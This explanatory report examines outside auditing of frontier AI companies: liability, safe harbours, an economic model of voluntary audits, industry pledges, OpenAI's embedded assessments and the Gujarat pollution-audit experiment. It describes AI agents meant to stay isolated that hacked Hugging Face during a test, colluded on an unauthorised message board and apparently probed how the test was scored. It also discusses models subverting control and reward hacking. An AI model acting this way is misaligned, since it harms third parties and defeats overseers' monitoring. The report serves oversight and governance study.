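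Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can also help a company that is sued, by showing that it took reasonable care before anything went wrong. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company responded to the July attack in part by publishing "detailed technical and independent reports". He added that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

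Staying quiet also carries legal risks. Bonta's lawyers accuse OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Earlier the same month, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law, without needing an auditor's findings to do so. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on their behalf, opens with incidents taken from press reports, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

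### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from legal action if they follow certain conditions. Most proposals for AI protect the people who test models. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, pointed out that companies' terms of service can forbid ordinary safety research, such as trying to make a model produce harmful answers. Researchers who did it anyway risked losing their accounts or being sued.

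Researchers have asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't give access only to researchers they liked.

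*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for testers to report flaws, and programmes through which developers would receive the reports and protect the people who send them. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

Critics worry that safe harbours create a liability gap, in which a victim has nobody to sue. For example, testers working for Larkfield might set up a cyber evaluation badly, and the model might break into a hospital's network. Such an accident is plausible, given what happened at two of OpenAI's testing partners. If the law shields the testers because they acted in good faith, and Larkfield persuades a court that it took reasonable care by hiring them, the hospital may have to pay for the damage itself.

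The size of the liability gap depends on who grants the protection. When a company promises not to sue researchers, it gives up only its own claims, and a third party such as a hospital can still sue. A legislature could remove that party's right to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend targeted safe harbours that avoid a liability gap and cover only auditors who follow established best practice. This seems sensible, but judges will find it hard to apply until the field agrees on best practice.

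Protecting testers does little for a developer that fears its own audit report will be used against it in court. American aviation law goes further by barring parties to a damages suit from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can use the underlying facts. Lawmakers could treat AI audits the same way, which would make it safer for developers to be candid. But victims, who are least able to pay for their own investigation, would lose the use of the auditor's conclusions. And if the rule covered only damages suits, a state that seeks penalties and court orders, as California does, could still use the reports.

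### Bad publicity

Companies seldom cite embarrassment as a reason to limit an audit, but the terms they set can protect them from it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face attack and confined it to the week of the attack. OpenAI's agents had been hacking through other systems for two months. METR wrote 91 pages about that week, and OpenAI covered the whole period in 38. The narrow scope may have had innocent reasons, such as the few days the researchers had on site, but for most of the period the public has only the company's account.

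Developers can fairly complain that whichever company searches hardest for incidents will tend to find the most, and that readers can't tell from a headline about 80 incidents how hard its rivals looked. Audits against a common standard would help by making the searches more comparable.

Contracts can also protect a company from unfair findings. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule guards against a report built on one employee's careless remark, but it gives OpenAI some control over what readers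 learn from its staff.

### Doubts about the auditors

OpenAI has defended the limited access it gives evaluators by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. This is a reasonable concern, because an incompetent auditor could delay a safe model or wrongly reassure people about a dangerous one. Even good auditors work with unreliable tools. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI models his team used to analyse the Hugging Face attack were often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning, and he called the analysis "very credulous".

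METR and Redwood's short review of OpenAI's monitoring is decent evidence that outsiders can find technical faults. But judging a whole company takes a wider range of skills, including security, governance and accounting for chip use, and few organisations have them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia and earn accreditation, under an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. The problem is partly circular, because auditors can't gain experience of deep audits until developers let them do some.

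### Rivals who escape the burden

Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing will always cost something, so a responsible developer that volunteers for it may fall behind one that doesn't. Economists have argued that good firms should volunteer anyway, because customers will be suspicious of any firm that stays silent. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and Jovanovic added a cost of disclosure in 1982.

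Suppose firms' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each firm knows its own quality. Customers don't know it, so they pay each firm a price equal to its expected quality. Without audits, every firm gets 50, the average. An audit reveals a firm's exact quality and costs *c*, in the same units as the price.

If audits are free, every firm above 50 gains from having one. Customers then know that the unaudited firms are between 0 and 50, so they pay those firms only 25. Now every firm above 25 wants an audit, which lowers the price paid to the rest again. This repeats until only the worst firm has nothing to gain.

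If an audit costs *c*, the process stops earlier. Suppose a firm of quality *t* is indifferent between having an audit and not having one. It earns *t* − *c* if it has the audit, and if it doesn't, customers group it with the firms below it and pay the group's average, *t*/2. These amounts are equal for the indifferent firm, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of an audit | Firms that volunteer | Price paid to unaudited firms |
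|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | None are left |
| 20 | Those above 40 | 20 |
| 50 or more | None | 50 |

If an audit costs 20, the lowest 40% of firms don't get one. If it costs 50, even a perfect firm would earn only 100 − 50 = 50, which it could get without an audit.

Besides the auditor's fee, an audit takes engineers' time, causes delay, and creates a risk of leaks and lawsuits. Reducing these burdens should lead more firms to accept audits. Some of them weigh more heavily on bad firms, though. For example, a firm that expects an auditor to find many problems has more reason to fear lawsuits than one that expects few.

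Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI. Customers may not be able to understand an audit. Suppose they notice only whether a firm has an audit badge, and any firm can buy one for 20. Customers pay firms with badges the average quality of that group, which is always 50 more than the average of the lower-quality firms without badges. Even the worst firm therefore wants a badge. Once every firm has one, customers again pay each firm 50, but each firm has spent 20 and customers still can't tell which firms are better.

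Many of the harms also fall on people who aren't customers. Hugging Face suffered an attack because of how OpenAI tested its models, and a ChatGPT buyer would not have paid much extra to prevent it. If customers value only half of a firm's safety *t*, a firm is indifferent to an audit costing *c* when *t*/2 − *c* = *t*/4, so *t* = 4*c*. At a cost of 20, four-fifths of firms now decline the audit, and at 25 no firm volunteers.

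Audits also differ in depth. In the model, every audit reveals the truth, but a real developer can choose a light audit that is unlikely to find its worst problems. An informed buyer might ask why the developer didn't choose a deeper audit, but one who doesn't know the difference will give it the same credit as a competitor that paid for a deeper one.

The model also assumes that firms know how safe they are, but OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days later. If no firm knew its quality, each could expect 50 − *c* after a published audit and 50 without one, so none would volunteer if the audit cost anything.

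### Whether audits should be compulsory

If responsible firms won't volunteer for audits, a government could require them of all developers, which would at least stop careless rivals from gaining an advantage. Some opponents think this would entrench the largest companies. In 2024 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a California bill with an annual audit requirement, and argued that it would burden start-ups. Brundage and colleagues expect auditing to become "a normal part of market entry", which could worry start-up founders.

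The history of financial auditing gives the critics some support. After the Enron scandal, Congress required listed companies to have auditors check their internal financial controls. Small companies complained that the cost burdened them most, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies.

The cost of an audit is unlikely to keep a company out of frontier AI development. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit would cost $1 million or more, while SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost over $100 million to train. They would also exempt companies that only build products on someone else's model from audits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained to The Indian Express that a corner shop faces more safety bureaucracy over a hot sandwich than OpenAI does over a swarm of AI agents.

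The critics have a stronger case if lawmakers later extend the rules to smaller developers, or if the standards are based on the practices of the companies that helped write them. Large developers already have the compliance staff and paperwork that such standards would probably require, while a newcomer with a different and perhaps safer way of working might have to set up a compliance department to explain its methods.

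Other critics expect compulsory audits to become a checklist exercise. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become reassuring rituals while organisations learn to produce whatever records the auditors want. An AI company could similarly set up a risk committee that meets on schedule but never stops a launch. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and they want auditors to set their own criteria and widen the scope when they notice something odd.

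An open-ended audit is harder to game than a fixed checklist, but it costs more and is less predictable, so small developers have more trouble planning for it. A company with a large legal department can also spend months disputing the audit's scope.

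## What developers have agreed to without a law

American AI companies volunteered most of the access that outsiders have had to them. Early promises led mainly to tests of models that were nearly ready for release. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders access to more of their internal records and systems, on terms the companies largely set.

### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

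In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test new models before release for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they consider intolerable and what they will do as a model approaches them. The Seoul commitments required little outside checking. Signatories had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by stating that it had involved none.

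Companies kept these promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on their public conduct. OpenAI got the highest score, 83%, but the average was 53%, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

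Several large developers published frameworks by the Seoul deadline of February 2025, but xAI had only a draft and didn't finish it until August. That month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information only weeks later.

Some outside testing also began before the promises. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Outside teams tested GPT-5 for deception, offensive hacking, and the ability to plan laboratory experiments and work alone on long tasks. The company told the Future of Life Institute that the testers of its o3 model included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes.

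These tests reached the third step of acceptance, access, but testers mostly got access to models rather than to the company behind them. OpenAI partly controlled what was published. It said it reported testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

At least one outsider had received much more access to a company. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Anthropic had recently given employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research. So when company leaders promised something similar in September 2026, they were proposing to expand what a developer had already tried with one person.

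### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI endorsed outside evaluation again on 29 May 2026 in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR's report of 26 August found that agents supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised message board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

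OpenAI let in three investigators: two METR employees and Greenblatt, whom METR had brought in from outside. They didn't have an open-ended right to investigate. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the outputs of the AI agents the investigators had used for analysis were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. More days on site would have let the team check more of the analysis by hand, but wouldn't have solved the second problem.

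Still, this was a large advance on testing a model before launch. Outsiders examined a real failure using the agents' messages and reasoning, and METR published its findings at length. OpenAI went part of the way to the fourth step by allowing the release of findings that embarrassed it, but it limited the investigation to the week of the attack.

METR and Redwood's separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring led the company to patch its safeguards. But according to Reuters, the reviewers could not disclose redactions independently, as evaluators could in some earlier evaluations. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

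### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its competitors. CNBC reports that Amodei wrote the essay after researchers left Anthropic and warned that AI could threaten human existence.

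Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the pledge the same day. His phrase "employee-like access" set a demanding standard, because an employee can usually follow a problem from one team to another without negotiating each conversation. But Altman hadn't said which sort of employee he meant, and an engineer and an accountant at the same company can see very different things.

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluators before the end of September. The evaluators, from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic would pay for the work. It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about trying out "elements" of embedded evaluation.

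Anthropic named Faculty as its evaluator within weeks of endorsing the idea of embedded evaluators, moving faster than OpenAI. But the announcement alone doesn't establish that Faculty has employee-level access. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. NPR lists xAI under its newer name, SpaceXAI. The document is one page long and describes four layers of control, which the National Law Review sets out:

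1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The risks to watch include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
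4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal and external reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Banks and listed companies use much the same structure. The second and third layers exist because managers have an interest in believing that their own controls work, and the fourth lets an auditor report to someone above those managers.

The accord doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor or what standard the auditor should apply. Companies don't have to publish the reports. No federal agency checks whether they comply, and there is no penalty if they don't. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is probably a fair description. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they left open the possibility of making the steps law.

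Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could satisfy all four layers with little effort. It hires the consultants who designed its monitoring system to spend three weeks checking that system. They report that it works, the board committee reads the report, and Larkfield announces that it has passed an independent audit. The consultants don't examine the models that Larkfield uses only internally, because the contract doesn't mention them. A competitor that gave auditors with no ties to it a year and full access to its logs would meet the same commitment.

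Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the problem of unequal audits and asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from such rules. Her objection is still sound, because a customer told only that two companies each had an "independent assessment" can't tell which company learned anything from it.

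The board committee may prove to be the most useful layer, at least at OpenAI, which already has one. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the Altman trial revealed that the company's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, said it had met no pushback. Other delays followed when the committee asked for more data. The group complains that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used this power, but auditors have a reason to report problems to a committee that can delay a release.

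### The October dismissals at OpenAI

In October, before announcing any embedded evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR.

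OpenAI disputed their characterisation. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Both accounts could be true. An employee who tells an evaluator something important may be breaking a confidentiality rule, and the company may enforce that rule for ordinary security reasons or because it dislikes what the evaluator learned. To judge between these explanations, an outsider would need to know what information the employees handled, whether they had permission to share it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, none of which the public statements make clear.

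The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. His account is secondhand, and he had just lost his job, but it is plausible. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably say much less than the rules permit, which would weaken an audit that depends on candid interviews.

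### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments, involving four organisations. Apollo Research and METR were already familiar with the company. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means examining a model's internals to work out what it is doing.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
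|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly reassess its monitoring | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Findings public after redaction |
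| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Public report with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

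METR has the most freedom to follow its own leads, though only within one training run. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks, so it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. The terms Mowshowitz quotes let METR set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October, and the two had agreed only preliminarily on the second assessment, which covers monitoring.

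UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning results, including available records of the models' reasoning and rewards. Apollo can also question intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but the access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods.

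Those limits were causing friction by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had earlier called the pilot an ambitious first step but said its terms fell short of a credible embedded evaluation. If Meinke's description is right, Apollo might still learn whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but it could hardly conclude that models had never attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.

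Apollo's access to OpenAI's staff is also narrow. It can suggest employees for OpenAI to authorise, but if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Staff who want to raise a concern without their employer knowing would have to find another way. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally.

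Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the restrictions on evaluators. It states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. In return, Transluce may report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such a standard should make it easier to compare conditions at different companies, though it doesn't settle how to test a model for deception.

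Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. That restriction is awkward because some of the worst risks may come from such models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute to the committee if OpenAI's managers don't resolve it. The committee can therefore act on problems the public never hears about, but the public has to trust it to do so.

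Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks least like an audit, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. That may well make the models safer, but Goodfire is helping to build what an auditor would have to assess, so outsiders shouldn't count its work as an independent check.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

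OpenAI's agreements are known in unusual detail, partly because the assessors published many of the terms. The other signatories of the accord are harder to assess. The table compares each company's signed promises with some of the access outsiders have had.

| Developer | 2023 White House promises | 2024 Seoul promises | 2026 accord | Examples of outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Breach investigation; monitoring review; four embedded assessments |
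| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Employee-level access for one researcher by July 2025; embedded Faculty staff announced in September 2026 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | British government testing of Gemini 4 Argon; public weights for the smaller Gemma 3 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Public weights for its frontier model as of July 2025 |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Public weights for the older Grok-1 |

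The entries on published weights come from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, and they describe a different kind of openness from the other entries. Anyone could study Meta's model without asking Meta, but the weights did not reveal Meta's internal monitoring or release decisions. Google's testing arrangement also concerns the model more than the company.

Google, Meta and xAI promised outside assessment of their controls when they signed the accord. To show that they had moved from the second step to the third, they would need to name an auditor and say what it could see. The accord doesn't require them to do either publicly, so outsiders could hardly tell a company that had quietly let auditors in from one that had delayed for a year.

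### What moved the companies

OpenAI seems to have let outsiders in more because of the breach than because of any earlier promise. The company had a specific failure to explain, and its own explanation would have convinced few people. The monitoring review is a less certain example, because it began on 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Such a visit usually takes more than a day to arrange, so OpenAI may have planned the review before it knew what had happened.

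Competition and staff pressure probably explain the September pledges better. Amodei had lost researchers who were publicly alarmed, and Altman would have looked evasive if he had refused what a rival was offering. The accord then gave both companies a commitment they could cite. OpenAI did so when it announced the November agreements, but didn't mention Altman's more demanding promise.

California filed its lawsuit on the day OpenAI announced its assessors, too late for the filing to have brought about the agreements. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts, and Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November, three days before the suit. Fear of a lawsuit may have encouraged OpenAI earlier.

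ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while Mowshowitz credits the company for acting when nobody was forcing it. Mowshowitz is right in that no law required these agreements, but OpenAI was facing public anger, worried staff and a president who had just asked for outside auditors. It probably would have offered less without that pressure.

In August METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, but by November Apollo and Transluce had negotiated the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. This does OpenAI little harm if it redacts sparingly, and it makes heavy redaction embarrassing.

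OpenAI has kept control of the assessment's scope, which matters more than the redactions. It decides which models and periods the assessors study, which employees they may interview, and whether they get anything they request later. An evaluator can report that OpenAI refused a request, but not what it would have found had OpenAI agreed. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details.

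## Who pays the auditor and whether the findings can be trusted

An audit depends on the developer trusting the auditor with its secrets and the public trusting the auditor's verdict, usually without seeing the evidence. Measures that reassure one of them can worry the other.

### Secrets and verdicts

A developer that shows outsiders its training code will want a non-disclosure agreement to protect against leaks, and probably a look at the draft report to catch mistakes. But readers who know that the company saw the draft first can't tell whether any criticism was softened as a result.

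METR tried a compromise in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence about the risks from their own agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. METR says the companies had no editorial control, so they couldn't change its conclusions, but they could keep some of the supporting evidence out of the public report.

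Anthropic has since given six METR researchers freer terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three, which has both the most access and the most freedom to publish. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

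Technology that keeps an audit's inputs secret doesn't ensure that the public learns the result. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. AVERI put its questions and Google put its model weights into a sealed computing environment, so neither saw what the other had provided. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

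Staff who move between developers and auditors cause a similar problem. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that her team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees know where to look, and developers may be more willing to give them access. But Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that they may still own shares they can't yet sell, and that assessors may later take jobs at companies they assessed. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but long ones would disqualify many of the best candidates because the field is so short of people.

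Embedding auditors in a company has the same drawback. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, but warned that those who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, who also directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

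### How a fee affects a report

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, pays an audit firm $1 million a year, and the firm hopes to keep the work for four more years. This year the firm finds a serious problem. If a harsh report makes Larkfield 50 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, writing one costs the firm $2 million in expected fees. If the firm writes a mild report, there might be a 2% chance that people later learn it understated the problem, which would cost it $20 million in lost business. The expected cost of the mild report is therefore $400,000, so the firm has a financial incentive to write that one.

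An auditor generally has a financial reason to soften its findings when the added chance of losing the client over a candid report, multiplied by the value of that client's future fees, is greater than the chance that someone exposes a softened report, multiplied by what exposure would cost.

Even without a bribe, an auditor may interpret doubtful evidence charitably or agree to leave a problematic system out of the audit. Other auditors then notice that lenient ones get hired, which gives them a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. A lenient auditor can also charge less, because it does little testing when the conclusion is settled in advance. Honest auditors lose work, and readers eventually stop relying on any of the reports.

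Koivula and Tlaie give the standard example of an auditor with a conflict of interest, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and ignored signs of fraud. AI auditors have the same conflict when the developer pays them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, and the highest is an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and has enforceable rights of access. It puts most current audits of algorithms below the top grade because the audited company pays the separate organisation that does them.

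### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence about changing this arrangement comes from factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the plant and the state's pollution control board. The other rules were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

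Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
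2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900.
3. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

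Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Textile plants were the most common kind in the sample, and a proper audit of one cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges recheck plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The table compares the two groups. "Dust" here means suspended particulate matter from boiler chimneys, and "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

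| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over rechecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the figure in the rechecks was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit, as the table shows.

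Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. They reported more pollution at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the new system.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because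 the same plants had long records of violations.

The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

A second part of the experiment doubled government inspections, from about two a year per plant to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the economists' report to their funder, presents preliminary results in which the extra visits produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The economists attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

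The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also note that the trial lasted only two years, and that the recheckers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

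At the time of the trial, the law in Gujarat had polluters pick their own auditors, and most other audit markets work in much the same way. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called this system a straw man and objected that nobody needed an expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better. However, it would have been hard to guess in advance how many of the reports were false.

In 2012, Gujarat's board approved a reform based on the study, and it introduced the reform three years later, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now assigns the auditors, but J-PAL says plants pay the fixed fee themselves. The board seems to have decided that who chooses the auditor and sets the price matters more than who pays. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test this arrangement.

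### What carries over to AI

The finding about firms that worked under both systems probably applies best to AI audits. It suggests that hiring conscientious auditors won't be enough if their livelihood depends on the company they audit. Gujarat's auditors also had the required degrees and certificates, so accreditation alone did not keep them honest.

The result about penalties is less encouraging for AI. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down, but a developer that gets a bad report under the White House accord, for example, faces no penalty. Honest auditing might still help the developer's directors or customers, but the Gujarat results give little reason to expect the developer to respond as the plants did.

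Measurement is also much harder in AI audits. Sulphur dioxide has a legal limit and a standard instrument, and a second team could repeat the reading ten days later. There is no agreed test for whether a model is trying to subvert its developer. Two honest teams could reach different answers, so a disagreement wouldn't show that the first team had been lenient, and nobody could fairly pay a bonus for accuracy.

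Gujarat's auditors could take their own samples from the chimney, whereas AI auditors often depend on logs that the developer's systems produce. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore treats independence of evidence as a separate question, asking whether the audited company could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing. It also asks whether the auditor's tools tend to miss the same problems as the company's. Suppose Larkfield's monitor and an auditor's AI model each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If the two models derive from the same earlier model and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%, whether or not Larkfield pays the auditor.

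Random assignment works better with many companies and auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a few dozen audit firms doing similar work. The accord has only six signatories, and a random draw might send a team of biologists to examine a reinforcement learning run. AI auditors also need weeks to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

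AI evaluators often depend on developers more for access than for money. METR takes no fee from the developers it evaluates, but they supply the models it tests and large numbers of tokens, the units in which companies bill for using a model. If METR loses access to the next model because of a harsh report, *qV* is still large, with *V* now measured in future research. A central fund wouldn't solve this unless the evaluator also had a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw.

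### Five remedies

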